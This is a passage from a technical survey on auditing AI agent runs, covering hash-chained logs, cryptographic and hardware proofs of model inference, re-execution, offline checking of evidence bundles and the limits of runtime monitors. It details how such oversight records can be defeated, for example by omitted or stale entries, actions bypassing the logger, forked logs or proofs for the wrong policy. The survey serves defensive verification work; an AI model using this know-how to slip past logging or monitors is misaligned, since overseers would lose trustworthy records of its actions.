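An outsider can therefore ask who holds which credentials instead of relying on a general assurance that the log is complete. A forgotten administrator account would violate premise 3. The lemma does not apply to anything outside the boundary, and it covers only lasting changes, although the assumption it supports also includes external effects such as sending data. For the file program's *Send*, the operator would also have to show that only the Effector can reach the network.

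The lemma guarantees that every change has an entry, but an entry can still be false. The Recorder seals each event before the Effector makes the change, so a crash between the two steps leaves an entry for a change that never happened. A faulty Effector could also report one change and make another, because the premises require it to send an event but not an accurate one. The third requirement, that entries match real events, still depends on trusting the Effector.

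The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run on a desktop computer. This raised the time for a single small action by 66%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but a batch of 50 parallel actions took only 4.4% longer. Most of the delay came from the Gateway's decision (1.1 milliseconds) and the Recorder's sealing (0.8 milliseconds). A policy with more rules would take longer to evaluate. A compressed trace of eight events takes up about 1.1 kilobytes, excluding the stored inputs. Those may take up 10 to 100 times as much space for an agent that reads long documents.

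In 10,000 trials each, the validator rejected every record that the team had tampered with and every record of a write without a Gateway decision. It accepted all unmodified records. Rhodes and Kang say the results confirm that the mechanism works as built but do not test its security. Every write in the experiment appeared in the record, so the trials could not show whether a real attacker could make a change that the Recorder does not capture.

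### Cryptographic proofs of a computation

The operator often runs the Gateway, the Recorder and the language model, and could replace any of them. An outsider may therefore want evidence that a stated program produced a stated output. One option is a *succinct cryptographic proof*. The prover takes the program, its input and any secret data, such as a model's weights, and produces the output and a proof file that takes much less computation to check than to generate.

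*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The prover writes the computation as equations over a finite set of numbers, such as the integers modulo a prime. It then *commits* to the weights and intermediate values by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes them. Finally, the prover shows that the committed values satisfy the equations, which many provers do with a protocol called *sumcheck*.

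A small example shows how sumcheck checks a claimed sum. Let *g*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + 2*b* + 3*ab*, where *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which sum to 9. The prover first adds *g* over both values of *b* and sends the result, 5*a* + 2. The verifier checks that its values at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9. The verifier then picks a random number *r* for *a*, and the prover must justify the value 5*r* + 2 in the same way for *b*. At the end, the verifier evaluates *g* at only one random point.

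A prover who claimed a sum of 10 would have to send a different formula, such as 6*a* + 2. That formula matches the true one only at *a* = 0, so a check at a number chosen randomly from billions almost certainly exposes the false claim. With *n* variables, the verifier runs *n* such rounds instead of adding 2ⁿ terms. A hash of the earlier messages can supply the random choices, which lets anyone check the stored proof later without contacting the prover.

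Proving a language model's reply this way was impractical until recently. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) compared the options in *VET Your Agent* and judged such proofs suitable only for small networks, but newer systems have made that judgment outdated. The table compares zkLLM, a 2024 prover, with three current ones. The figures for zkLLM and for Attestable, a company's system, come from Xia and colleagues.

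| System | Language model | Tokens proved per second, one GPU | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | under 200 kB | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | 18.8 MB | 21 s |

The systems ran on different GPUs with inputs of different lengths, so their speeds indicate the scale of progress but can't be used to rank them. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

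Proofs still take a lot of computation to produce. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time. The provider also spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment then serves about 16 million requests.

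Anyone checking a proof has to trust the mathematics of the proof system, the checking program and the source of the model's fingerprint. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol secure in Lean. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with their fast C++ verifier on every test proof. However, according to Help Net Security, they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

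A proof also needs an exactly defined function. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the additions, and one changed token alters everything after it. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove integer versions of their models, and the provider must run those versions. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chooses the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider using conventional software would therefore fail a check against the integer model.

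The proofs also differ in what they cover. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks one token per request by default and can check a whole reply only against a looser criterion, whereas Sable covers every token, the random sampling and the point where the reply stops. However, FlashProve hides the weights, while Sable's proofs would reveal them after about 19,000 uses.

A faster method checks only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals those along a path through the network. Proving takes milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on which zkLLM needed 388 seconds. The check can miss an error outside that path.

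### Trusted hardware and repeated execution

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change. The operator loads a program and its input. The hardware hashes the software at launch, and the output comes with an *attestation*, a statement of that hash signed with a key that the chip protects. A verifier compares the hash with the expected program's hash.

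Grigor and colleagues estimate that a program in such an environment takes at most 1.3 times as long as usual, which makes this by far the fastest way to prove that a large model ran. However, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area, from which attackers have extracted keys. An attestation may also omit something important. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models on such hardware, explains that an attestation measures the machine's initial state. The company therefore publishes a separate commitment to the model's weights and binds it to the server, so that clients can check which weights are in use.

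Trusted hardware could also protect the log. If the Recorder ran on it, the operator would never hold the Recorder's signing key and could not rewrite the chain. The operator could still switch the Recorder off or act through another machine.

In the third method, *independent re-execution*, other parties run the same program again on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This needs no special hardware. If a committee does the re-execution, a verifier must trust that most members are honest, and the total computation grows with each member. Other schemes run the program once and repeat it only if someone objects. This keeps the computation close to that of a single run, but at least one honest party must monitor the results.

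Re-execution works best for small programs without randomness, as when LeanGuard replayed its stored decisions. Language models are harder to re-execute because of floating-point rounding. *TOPLOC* deals with this by storing a 258-byte summary of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A verifier recomputes the values and accepts small deviations. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, and verification took less time than the original inference. However, the evidence is statistical, and the verifier needs the model's weights.

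Repeating an agent's tool calls would give different answers when the tools return live data, so Rhodes and Kang have the replay read stored responses instead. They prove that the replay reproduces the original result if the software is deterministic and the record includes every input. A replay with invented responses would also succeed, so re-execution confirms the computation but not that the inputs are genuine.

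### Different evidence for different parts of an agent

Many agents combine a small control program with language models and tools that other companies run. The *VET* framework of Grigor and colleagues allows each part to be verified by a different method. An *Agent Identity Document* lists the model, the tools and the method for verifying each one. Grigor and colleagues prove that if every method is sound, an attacker cannot pass off a forged output as the agent's. This result holds only against attackers that every method can withstand.

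VET assumes that the outside services are honest and that the *host*, the machine running the control program, is not. The host might falsely claim that a model recommended a trade. An ordinary encrypted web connection does not rule this out, because the host holds the session's keys and could invent a transcript afterwards.

The team's main remedy is a *Web Proof*. A third party, the *notary*, shares the keys for the connection, so neither the host nor the notary can complete it alone. Only the host sees the messages. The notary signs a commitment to them, and the host can later reveal selected parts while hiding secrets such as passwords. The service at the other end needs no changes. An alternative with less overhead sends the messages through a proxy in trusted hardware, but the proxy can read their content.

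Grigor and colleagues timed single requests of 500 bytes with replies of one kilobyte:

| Language model | Direct request | Proxy in trusted hardware | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |

The time a Web Proof adds depends on the length of the messages, not the size of the model. Later messages take longer because each request repeats the conversation so far. The team describes the overhead as typically below a factor of three, but it was almost eight for the fastest model by the 32nd message. Shortening the history with periodic summaries would reduce this overhead.

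As a case study, the team built a trading agent that gets public market data through the proxy and uses Web Proofs when it gets decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5. A proved decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds through the proxy. The delay is acceptable for occasional trades.

VET does not show that a record is complete. The host can withhold outputs, so it could ask for a decision ten times and publish only the one it likes. It can also present an old proof as new, because the proofs include no evidence of freshness. Preventing this would require something like the Effector's exclusive credentials for placing trades.

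The mechanisms meet different requirements:

| Mechanism | Entries unaltered | No entry missing | Entries match real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with signatures | yes, if the key is safe and the latest hash known | only for gaps inside the chain | no |
| Effector with exclusive credentials | no | yes, for changes within the boundary | only if the Effector is accurate |
| Cryptographic proof | for the proved inputs and outputs | no | for the computation, not its outside effects |
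| Trusted hardware | for attested outputs | no | for the computation, if the hardware is secure |
| Re-execution | for outputs, given genuine inputs | no | for the computation, given genuine inputs |
| Web Proof | for the exchanged messages | no | for what the service replied |

Even a Web Proof shows only what the server replied. If a mail server replies "sent", the verifier still has to trust that the server sent the message.

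### Proof of execution and proof of safety

Suppose a programmer forgets the approval check in the file program. A cryptographic proof of its run would still be valid, and would show that this program, given this input, sent an unapproved file. In the three-line argument, a proof of execution can establish the premise "this run is a run of program *Q*". Concluding that the run was safe still requires a theorem that every run of *Q* is safe.

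Nobody has such a theorem for a large language model, so proving which model produced an action does not show that the action is safe. Knowing that a provider is running the model that outside evaluators tested can still be useful. Rhodes and Kang note a similar limit in their own design, where a contract that authorises harmful actions leads to a valid record of a harmful run.

For a conformance check, proving that the policy monitor ran is more useful than proving which model proposed the actions. Tether's safety theorem, for example, holds for any model. Evidence that the monitor evaluated the proved policy on the real actions, and that no action bypassed it, would connect the theorem to the run. The monitor is small and deterministic, so re-executing it is usually enough to show that it decided correctly.

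## Verifying the evidence offline

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI agent stayed within its safety envelope during a run last month. She does not trust the operator and has no access to its systems. She receives an *evidence bundle*, a set of files containing the proof, the policy, the starting state, the recorded requests and actions, the signatures and perhaps a verdict certificate.

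Anyone can create a key, sign an invented record with it and enclose the matching public key. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system that packages agent runs as evidence, therefore assumes that the verifier obtains the trusted key and the policy independently of the bundle. She also needs her own statement of the safety requirement and her own copies of the checking programs.

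| Step | What the auditor does | False pass if she skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof | runs the proof in the proof assistant and reads the theorem | the proof has a gap, or the theorem is weaker than the requirement |
| 2. Version | compares the policy and model in the proof with those used in the run | she applies a proof about one policy to a run under another |
| 3. Record | checks signatures, order and completeness | the operator has deleted the one upload that broke the rules |
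| 4. Events | recomputes the abstract events from the raw records | a copy of a secret file appears in the trace as a harmless write |
| 5. Start | checks the initial state | the trace begins with a file marked as approved that nobody approved |
| 6. Verdict | reruns the monitor or validates its certificate | the operator's monitor had a bug or never ran |
| 7. Statement | writes down the verdict with its assumptions | a reader takes a pass for the supplied record as a pass for everything the agent did |

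### Checking the proof and reading the theorem

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict ways to check that a theorem has a valid proof:

- **List the axioms.** Lean's editor marks a theorem as proved even if a lemma it relies on contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by listing everything the theorem assumes. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any other needs an explanation.
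- **Replay the stored proof.** The tool lean4checker sends the compiled proof through Lean's kernel again. This catches code that added a theorem without the kernel's approval.
- **Compare the statement.** With the tool comparator, the auditor writes the theorem statement herself. The tool builds the supplied proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves her statement.

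The Reference recommends comparator for high-risk cases, because building someone else's Lean project can run arbitrary code on the auditor's computer. The Reference also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. This caution applies to a bundle from a system like Tether, whose proofs were written by language models. Even with comparator, the auditor still trusts Lean's logic and kernel, the tool, the sandbox and her own statement.

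*StatClaim* (2026), a system that certifies claims about statistical studies, automates a similar check. Its offline command regenerates the theorem a certificate should prove, then reruns the proof and the axiom check with the recorded versions of the source code and its dependencies.

A valid proof may still cover too few cases. Sistla and colleagues give two theorems stating that Secret data never enter the agent's context. One starts from a single fixed set of labels, and the other from every state in which the context taint is at most Sensitive. Tether's labels change from task to task, so the first theorem does not cover runs that begin with different labels.

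### A valid bundle for the wrong policy

For the file program, suppose Lean has verified *if sent, then approved* for policy version 3, in which *Queue* requires approval. The operator then adds an exception that lets the program queue files from a `templates` folder without approval. This is version 4. The bundle contains the version 3 proof, the version 4 policy file and this record, with shortened hashes:

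| Entry | Event | Decision | Policy hash | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queue templates/offer.txt | allow | c90e | valid |
| 2 | Send templates/offer.txt | allow | c90e | valid |

The auditor gets these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof of *if sent, then approved* | valid |
| Signatures and hash chain | valid |
| Initial state | all three variables false, as the theorem requires |
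| Decisions recomputed with the enclosed policy | both match the record |
| Hash of the enclosed policy | c90e, as in both entries |
| Hash of the policy in the proof | 4b1d |

Without the last line, she would conclude that the run was safe, although the program sent an unapproved file. The operator may simply have forgotten to redo the proof, with no intent to deceive. Sistla and colleagues revised their policy in a loop, with a language model proposing changes and Lean rechecking the invariants. A team that works this way could easily include the proof of an earlier revision by mistake.

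The auditor can still replay the events under version 3, which denies *Queue* at entry 1, so the run fails the conformance check. If the record had been *Approve, Queue, Send*, the replay would pass and the theorem would cover the run, even though the program was using version 4. The three-line argument requires only that the proved model permits the recorded run. If the versions differ, she therefore has to recompute the decisions under the proved policy instead of relying on the recorded ones.

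If software hashes the policy file only when it issues a receipt, the receipt can show the wrong policy version, because the file may have been edited since the decision. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes a system that avoids this when recording permission decisions for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. It hashes the policy when it makes a decision, saves the hash to a log before the action may proceed, and copies that hash into any signed receipt issued later. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also proposes receipts with a policy version and hash, and its validator replays each decision under the reconstructed policy.

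For Tether, the hash has to cover the task's labels and host lists as well as the rules. A single source hash can identify both the monitor and the proved policy because they share Lean definitions. Sistla and colleagues suggest that deployments could run faster by using a version written in a language like Rust and tested against the Lean original. An auditor of such a deployment would need to identify both programs or recompute the decisions in Lean.

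### Checking the record

Valid signatures do not guarantee that the signed files agree with each other. CATP's receipts repeat fields from the log, such as the decision and the tool's name. Zhou used a test signing key to create receipts that contradicted their log entries. Five kinds of contradiction passed verification because the verifier did not compare the repeated fields with the log. After Zhou added the comparisons, all 13 test cases gave the expected result. An offline check took about 174 milliseconds.

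To detect missing entries at the end of a log, the auditor needs a *checkpoint* from someone other than the operator. A checkpoint is a short commitment to the log's contents at one point. Zhou tested this with a log of 600 entries and a checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed a deletion that left 350 entries, but not one that left 550.

A checkpoint cannot reveal actions that the logger never recorded, so the verifier still needs evidence, such as exclusive credentials, that no action could bypass the logger. In tests of NovaFabric, the records contained every expected call to a model or to a tool on the system's standard interface. But they covered only 65% of the evidence that the test scenarios called for, because the system does not yet capture some kinds of events.

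### Recomputing the events and checking the start

CATP can also lose information before anyone signs it. Its Codex adapter joins a command's arguments with spaces, so a command to delete one file named `old report.txt` and a command to delete two files, `old` and `report.txt`, would become the same action with the same hash. CATP leaves the raw request out of its evidence because the request may contain secrets, so an auditor cannot tell which command the agent proposed. To recompute the events, an auditor needs the raw records and the exact version of the abstraction function.

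The initial state must satisfy the theorem's hypotheses. *PerMIT*, for example, has one theorem for an agent that starts with an empty memory and another for any starting state that satisfies the invariant. The auditor needs the second theorem if the record begins in the middle of a run.

She also has to check that the initial state was accurate. In Tether, a file that matches none of the user's label patterns gets a default label. If the default is Public and a pattern protects the folder `payroll`, but the real folder is called `Payroll`, the salary files start out Public and the policy may let the agent upload them. The theorem still holds, because it only covers protection according to the initial labels. Hashes and signatures cannot reveal this mistake, so someone has to compare the labels with the files.

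### Rerunning the monitor and stating the verdict

If the trace contains every state, the auditor can evaluate the monitor condition on each step herself. Otherwise she can validate a certificate, such as one of WhyMon's proof trees. A proof assistant can also check the evidence. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* used Lean to check the recorded outcomes of 60 agent executions against the formal model.

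For a passing run of the file program, the final statement might read:

> The supplied record is a run of policy 4b1d. Lean confirms that every such run satisfies *if sent, then approved*. An outside checkpoint confirms the first 400 entries. This verdict assumes that the logger recorded every action accurately and that nobody else had its signing key.

### A2A-ForensicTrace

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which independent agents find one another and exchange tasks. Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, present an offline verifier for records of these exchanges. A bundle contains records, such as a request or an agent's published description of itself, and links between them. One link might connect an agent's description to the server address it gave. A signed receipt fixes a hash of the whole bundle and a *root hash* computed from all the records and links.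 The verifier works in three stages:

1. It checks the receipt with a key from outside the bundle and recomputes the hashes.
2. It checks that the required records are present and derives the links again from the records.
3. It applies six rules. One finds agents that used a capability they had not declared, and another finds agents that fetched a forbidden web address.

The result is "consistent", "anomaly indicated", "inconclusive" if evidence is missing, or "rejected" if the files are malformed or someone has altered them.

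Alshammari and colleagues tested the verifier on 240 runs. For each rule, they arranged 20 runs that should trigger it and 20 matched harmless runs. The verifier found the problem in all 120 runs that should trigger a rule, identified the right record each time, and raised no alarm on the harmless runs. The signatures and hashes were valid in all 240 runs, so a verifier that stopped after the first stage would have missed all 120 problems. The full check took a median of 1.61 milliseconds. In a separate test with 1,000 records and links, it took 30.85 milliseconds.

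The results show that the rules work on the cases they were written for, but they are weaker evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar incidents. A small language model chose one action per run and made the same choice in all 20 runs of each kind, so the 240 executions amount to about twelve scenarios. The team did not systematically tamper with signed bundles.

The verifier cannot detect events missing from the capture, false records that agree with each other, or a compromised signer. It does not establish who was responsible or what they intended. The tests did not cover streaming, push notifications or retries. The six rules check individual properties, so a "consistent" result does not show that the trace conforms to a model proved safe.

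### Messages between organisations

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) addresses disputes such as whether an insurance claim was based on a real test result. Each message has its own bundle, which contains the sender's signature, a signed checkpoint of the log and a proof that the log contains the message. A *profile* lists the further checks the verifier must make. It can require a witness's signature on the checkpoint, proof that the log has only grown, a check of the full checkpoint history, and evidence that the sender was authorised to act for someone else.

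The timing experiment used 300 synthetic healthcare cases, each with four messages (a referral, a scan order, a result and an insurance claim), which made 1,200 bundles. With every check on, verifying a claim took a median of 930 milliseconds and the other messages about 650. Without the checkpoint history check, a claim took 352 milliseconds. That check verifies two signatures for each of 1,200 records, and the verifier runs it twice for a claim, once for the claim and once for the result it relies on. These times include starting a new Python process, so they are not comparable with A2A-ForensicTrace's 1.61 milliseconds.

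In a separate test, the verifier rejected all 17 corrupted or incomplete cases. Alshammari and Bahsi also took a claim that relied on one test result and supplied a different, valid result for the same case and examination. An earlier version of the verifier accepted the substitute in all 50 trials because it didn't check which result the claim referred to. This is the same kind of error as accepting a valid proof of the wrong policy. They then added a signed reference to the exact message and its place in the log, and the corrected verifier rejected all 200 wrong references.

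In 280 of 400 trials with damaged files, the verifier stopped with an unhandled error instead of rejecting the file. After the verifier was repaired, it rejected all 400.

An operator could also choose a profile that is easier to pass. With the authorisation check switched off, the verifier accepted all ten bundles containing an authorisation for a different message, as it was designed to do. A message that passes a weaker profile may not meet the policy the organisations agreed on, so the auditor must obtain the profile independently too.

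A pass does not show that the message arrived or that the recipient acted on it correctly. Evidence that the recipient admitted a message for processing requires a receipt signed by the recipient. In the prototype, the same administrators ran the log and the witness, so the witness's signature was not independent evidence.

### Revoked keys and conflicting logs

If someone steals the logger's key and the operator revokes it a week later, the thief's signatures still pass the mathematical check, and an offline auditor knows only about the revocations on her latest list. Alshammari and colleagues recommend that organisations keep old keys with dated revocation information. Alshammari and Bahsi add that a revocation record should include the period in which the key may have been compromised, if known.

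Evidence can still be useful after a later revocation. Rhodes and Kang apply this principle to the contracts that give agents their permissions. An action that was valid at time 3 remains valid even if the contract is revoked at time 5. Whether to still accept a certificate for that action today is a separate question.

If a key is stolen, this reasoning depends on reliable dates, because the thief can write any date into a forged record. NovaFabric attaches a timestamp from an outside authority. If that authority is honest, a record forged after the theft cannot get a timestamp from before it. Timestamps do not help against the key's rightful holder, who can sign a false record at the time of the run.

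A dishonest operator could also keep two internally consistent logs and show each to a different auditor. Neither auditor can detect this from her own bundle. The auditors can compare checkpoints, or require independent witnesses to sign every checkpoint, as in NovaFabric's design. An offline auditor who relies on these signatures has to trust the witnesses not to sign checkpoints from both logs.

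The operator might instead supply a valid bundle from an older run. Alshammari and colleagues advise investigators to compare the receipt with an independent record of the expected incident and its root hash. The signing date alone does not show that a bundle is the latest version.

### Redaction and partial disclosure

Agents' logs may contain medical records, private messages or passwords. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log stores such data where they are hardest to delete. *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes each entry's hash from a hash of the private content, so the operator can later erase the content without breaking the hash chain. The recorded decision remains visible. But if the erased content included an email's recipient, the auditor can no longer check whether the policy allowed that recipient and has to trust the recorded decision.

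NovaFabric signs a statement of where its scanner found a secret and how the scanner removed it. After its rules were repaired, the scanner found all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. The signed statement cannot show that no other secrets remain, because the scanner searches only for known patterns.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with a separate key, so the operator can open only three events out of a thousand for an auditor. This suits an investigation of one incident, but not a conformance check that must follow the state through the whole run. In Tether, for example, whether an upload at event 900 is allowed may depend on a copy made at event 12. The protection also depends on the operator's cooperation, because a court could order the release of a key that opens every event in a given period.

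Another option is to log only the facts that the policy needs. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* argues that, for a rule about outside emails, the log has to record whether the recipient is outside the company, but not the address. The auditor can replay the rule with that fact, but she has to trust the program that derived it from the address.

A cryptographic proof could reduce the need for this trust. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent supply a short proof that its action satisfies an agreed rule. A verifier can check the proof without seeing all the private data. Such proofs are harder to construct when authority passes through several organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* leaves open which facts about such a chain of authority can be proved, what resources that would take, and whether the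 proofs would be fast enough for an audit.

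## What a passing trace establishes and what it leaves open

If all the auditor's checks succeed and the file program's record passes, then every recorded state satisfied *if sent, then approved*, by the same reasoning as in Theorem 1 of ModelPlex. But none of the formal model's three variables describes the file's content. If the program rewrites the file after the approval and then sends it, the record is still *Approve, Queue, Send* and still passes. The run kept the property in the model's sense of "approved", even though nobody approved the text that was sent. A pass therefore establishes the property for one run only, at the level of detail of the model and the log.

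### Requirements without a time limit

A finite trace can refute a safety property, but it cannot refute a claim that something eventually happens, because the event may still occur later. It can sometimes confirm such a claim. For example, a trace in which the program sends the file confirms "the program eventually sends the file". But "the program eventually sends every approved file" cannot be confirmed while the program is running, because another file may be approved at any time and never sent.

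In such cases Bollig's monitors output "?", because some continuations of the record satisfy the requirement and others do not. A monitor for a "never" requirement cannot output "true" during a run, and a monitor for an "eventually" requirement cannot output "false", as *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains. A requirement is *monitorable* if every finite record has a continuation that leads to "true" or "false".

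| Requirement on a run without end | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program never sends an unapproved file | yes | no | yes |
| The program eventually sends the file | no | yes | yes |
| The next step is an approval | yes | yes | yes |
| The program keeps sending files forever | no | no | no |

Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. On a safe run, a monitor for the requirement in the top row outputs "?" forever.

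There are two ways around these limits. A deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property, which is violated if the record continues past the deadline without a send. If the auditor knows that the program has stopped for good, the record covers the whole run and settles even an "eventually" property with no deadline.

Knowing the formal model can also make a verdict possible. In one of Bollig's examples, a system idles for a while, produces either a result or an error, and then idles forever. Once the result appears, someone who knows the model can confirm that no error will occur, which someone who only watches the system can never do. However, this verdict assumes that later steps will follow the model, and a passing trace does not show that they will.

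### Requirements that compare runs

Even a complete record of one run cannot show whether a system meets a requirement that compares runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. A *hyperproperty* is a condition on a whole set of runs, whereas an ordinary property classifies each run as good or bad on its own.

The best-known example is *non-interference*, which requires that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, traces it to work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) defines it with pairs of runs:

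```
for all runs π₁ and π₂ of the system:
    if their public values are equal at the start,
    then their public values are equal at the end
```

Take a bank's program that answers status requests. Its formal model always replies "open", so the reply reveals nothing. The real program replies "open" only when the customer's balance, which is secret, is low:

| Run | Secret balance | Public request | Public reply | Conformance check |
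|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | status | open | passes |
| 2 | high | status | closed | fails |

Run 1's record alone could have come from a program that always replies "open", and run 2's from one that always replies "closed". Both programs would be secure. Only the two records together refute non-interference, because the requests are the same and the replies differ.

Run 1 also leaked the secret, since anyone who knows how the real program works can infer from "open" that the balance is low. An auditor who receives only run 1 still sees a pass, because the leak depends on what the program would have replied to a customer with a high balance, which the record of run 1 does not contain.

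A monitor can look for violations when it has several traces. *Monitoring Hyperproperties With Prefix Transducers* (2023) defines a *k-safety* requirement as one whose violations always show in at most *k* finite traces, and its algorithm runs a monitor on every group of *k* traces. For non-interference, *k* is 2, so 1,000 traces make 499,500 pairs to check. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues developed optimisations that greatly reduce the memory such monitoring needs in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018).

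Two records cannot always be combined to prove a violation. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) considers the rule that once a server has received a query, it must not be able both to answer it and to allocate more memory. Suppose one record shows a query followed by an answer, and another shows a query followed by a memory allocation. These records do not prove a violation, because the server may have been in a different state after each query. They would prove one if receiving a query always led to the same state.

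### Which comparisons carry over from the model

The auditor may have grounds to believe that *every* run of the real system is a run of the formal model. If that is true and the model satisfies non-interference, then the system does too, because any two of its runs are also runs of the model. The same argument works for every *subset-closed* hyperproperty, which *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) defines as one that remains true when runs are removed from the set. Every ordinary property of single runs is subset-closed. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) applies this argument to compilers, showing that if a compiled program has no traces that its source program lacks, and the source satisfies non-interference, then the compiled program does too.

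The argument fails for requirements that certain runs must *exist*. An example is *generalized non-interference*, which allows random outputs. According to *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020), it requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public behaviour of the other. Suppose a formal model allows the public output to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, while the real program simply copies the secret to the output:

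| Secret | Public output | Run of the model? | Run of the real program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Both runs of the real program are also runs of the model, so every trace the program can produce passes the conformance check. But anyone who sees the program's output knows the secret. The model hides the secret because it also allows two runs that the program lacks.

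*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives a more realistic case, in which several parts of a program share a data structure called a stack. A published implementation of the stack behaves only in ways that the simple specification allows. But with this implementation, someone who controls the order in which the parts run can force a public variable to equal a secret one, which is impossible with the stack in the specification.

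Watching more runs does not solve the problem, because the missing run may still occur. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that requirements of this form, "for every run there is another", are generally not monitorable without further knowledge of the system. Information-flow labels such as Tether's avoid comparing runs by tracking labelled data within a single run, but they guarantee less than non-interference.

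### A conforming run and a conforming system

Let *R* be the set of all runs the real system can produce. A conformance check shows that one member of *R* belongs to *M*, the runs of the formal model. If all of *R* lay within *M*, the safety theorem would cover every future run and nobody would need to check any of them. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, a paper from November, define three versions of this stronger claim for physical systems:

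| Relation | What the model must be able to reproduce | What carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | every output the system can have, at each time step separately | limits on the outputs, such as a maximum angle |
| Trace conformance | every whole sequence of outputs | also requirements on how outputs follow one another |
| Simulation conformance | every whole sequence of states and outputs together | also requirements on the internal states |

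Their example is a pendulum at rest. In the model, a disturbance moves it to the angle *a* or −*a*, and it stays there for both readings, so the possible sequences are (*a*, *a*) and (−*a*, −*a*). Suppose a real pendulum could also produce (*a*, −*a*). Reachset conformance would still hold, because the model allows both angles at each time step, but trace conformance would not. "The angle never exceeds *a*" would carry over to this pendulum, but "the second reading equals the first" would not.

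For such limits on outputs, reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient, as Lützow and Althoff (2024) note in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*. The check in the three-line argument corresponds to trace conformance for a single run, or to simulation conformance if the log contains the states.

One measured output outside the model's reachable set refutes all three relations, but passing tests cannot prove any of them, however many are run. The system may behave differently with an input or disturbance that nobody tried. The exact relations "cannot be certified from finite data", in the words of the November paper.

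Testers can search for a counterexample instead of waiting for one. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, run a model and its implementation from the same starting conditions with the same inputs. An optimisation tool varies those conditions and inputs to make the outputs differ as much as possible. A large difference is a definite counterexample, but failing to find one is only probabilistic evidence of conformance.

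Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff instead widen the model until it covers the measured runs. They start from given equations and calculate the smallest uncertainties that make the model fit. In one experiment the simulated pendulum was 5% longer than the equations assumed. They fitted models to 200 runs, tested them on 100 new ones, and repeated this 50 times. The averages were:

| Relation used for fitting | New runs within the reachable sets | New output sequences reproduced | New state-and-output sequences reproduced |
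|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation | 100% | 100% | 99% |

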